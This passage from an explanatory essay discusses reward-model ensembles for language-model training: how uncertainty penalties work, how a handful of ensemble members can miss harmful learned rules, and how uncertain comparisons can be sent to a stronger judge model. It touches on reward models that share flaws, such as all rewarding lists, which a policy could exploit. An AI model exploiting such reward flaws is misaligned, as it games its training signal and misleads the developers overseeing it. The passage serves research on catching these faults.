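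These penalties take little compute once developers have the scores, but there may be too few scores to estimate the variance reliably. Hahami and colleagues calculate that with five models, the typical error in the estimated variance is about 71% of the true variance.

### What a handful of models can miss

The main objection to relying on an ensemble is that its members are only a sample of the good models. If 5% of the good models that training might return contain a particular harmful rule, there is a 77% chance that no model in an ensemble of five contains it. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of good models contain the rule, developers would need to train about 300 and find it in none of them.

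Even then, they would have sampled only the models their training procedure tends to produce. Marx and colleagues found far more disagreement by searching all possible linear models than by training 1,100 of them. Drawing thousands of samples from a Bayesian final layer takes little compute, but it doesn't help with faults in the layers below.

The objection matters less if developers inspect all five models and train the policy on the average of their rewards, because a harmful sixth model can't influence that policy. It matters more if they treat the five as evidence that the comparisons exclude a harmful rule, or that the next model they train won't learn one.

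Developers could look for a harmful reward model directly by training one to fit the comparisons as well as the others do while also giving a high score to a particular dangerous answer. If they succeed, they know that the comparisons don't rule out such a reward. If they fail, such a model might still exist, because training a neural network doesn't guarantee finding the best solution. For small decision trees, the algorithms that list every good tree can determine whether one exists.

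Still, disagreement can be a useful warning even if it proves nothing about the whole set. The best evidence comes from a related measure of uncertainty in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025). Xu, Lu and colleagues trained one model to compare pairs of answers and to estimate its uncertainty from how unlike its training data each pair was. On two benchmarks, the model's accuracy fell as this uncertainty rose. They then sent the most uncertain pairs to a slower but stronger language model to judge. For the same number of calls to the judge, this improved accuracy more than sending random pairs, and it also produced better policies.

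Xu and colleagues chose a single model that compares pairs of answers because ordinary reward models can appear to disagree even when they are equivalent. Their scores may differ only by a constant for each prompt. Developers who use ensembles can avoid this problem by comparing the gaps between answers' scores instead of the scores themselves.

Agreement among reward models is much weaker evidence that a score is right than disagreement is that a score is wrong. If five models all reward lists, as those Eisenstein and colleagues trained did, their scores for a list may be close together, and a penalty for uncertainty would barely reduce them. Sending uncertain answers to a judge wouldn't help either, because the lists wouldn't count as uncertain.
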